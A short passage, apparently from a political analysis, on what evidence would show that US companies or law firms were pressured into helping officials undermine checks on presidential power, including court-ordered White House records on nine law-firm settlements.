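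Evidence from the United States would be more convincing if it showed a company knowingly helping officials spy on political opponents, obstruct an election or disobey a court, after its own lawyers warned that the help was unlawful. Several such cases at rival companies, all caused by the same official's threats, would be strong evidence of a common pressure. A single company that helped out of loyalty to the president would show a different danger, because its competitors might not give in to threats.

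Documents could also settle whether the known cases involved more than they seem to. *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals* (Knezevich, 17 November 2026) reported that a federal judge had ordered the White House to produce its records on the law firms' agreements. If the records show that officials asked the firms to drop clients who were challenging the president, and that the firms did so, the settlements will look much more like help in weakening a check on his power. If the firms gave only the free work they announced and kept taking cases against the administration, it will be much harder to infer capture from the nine settlements.
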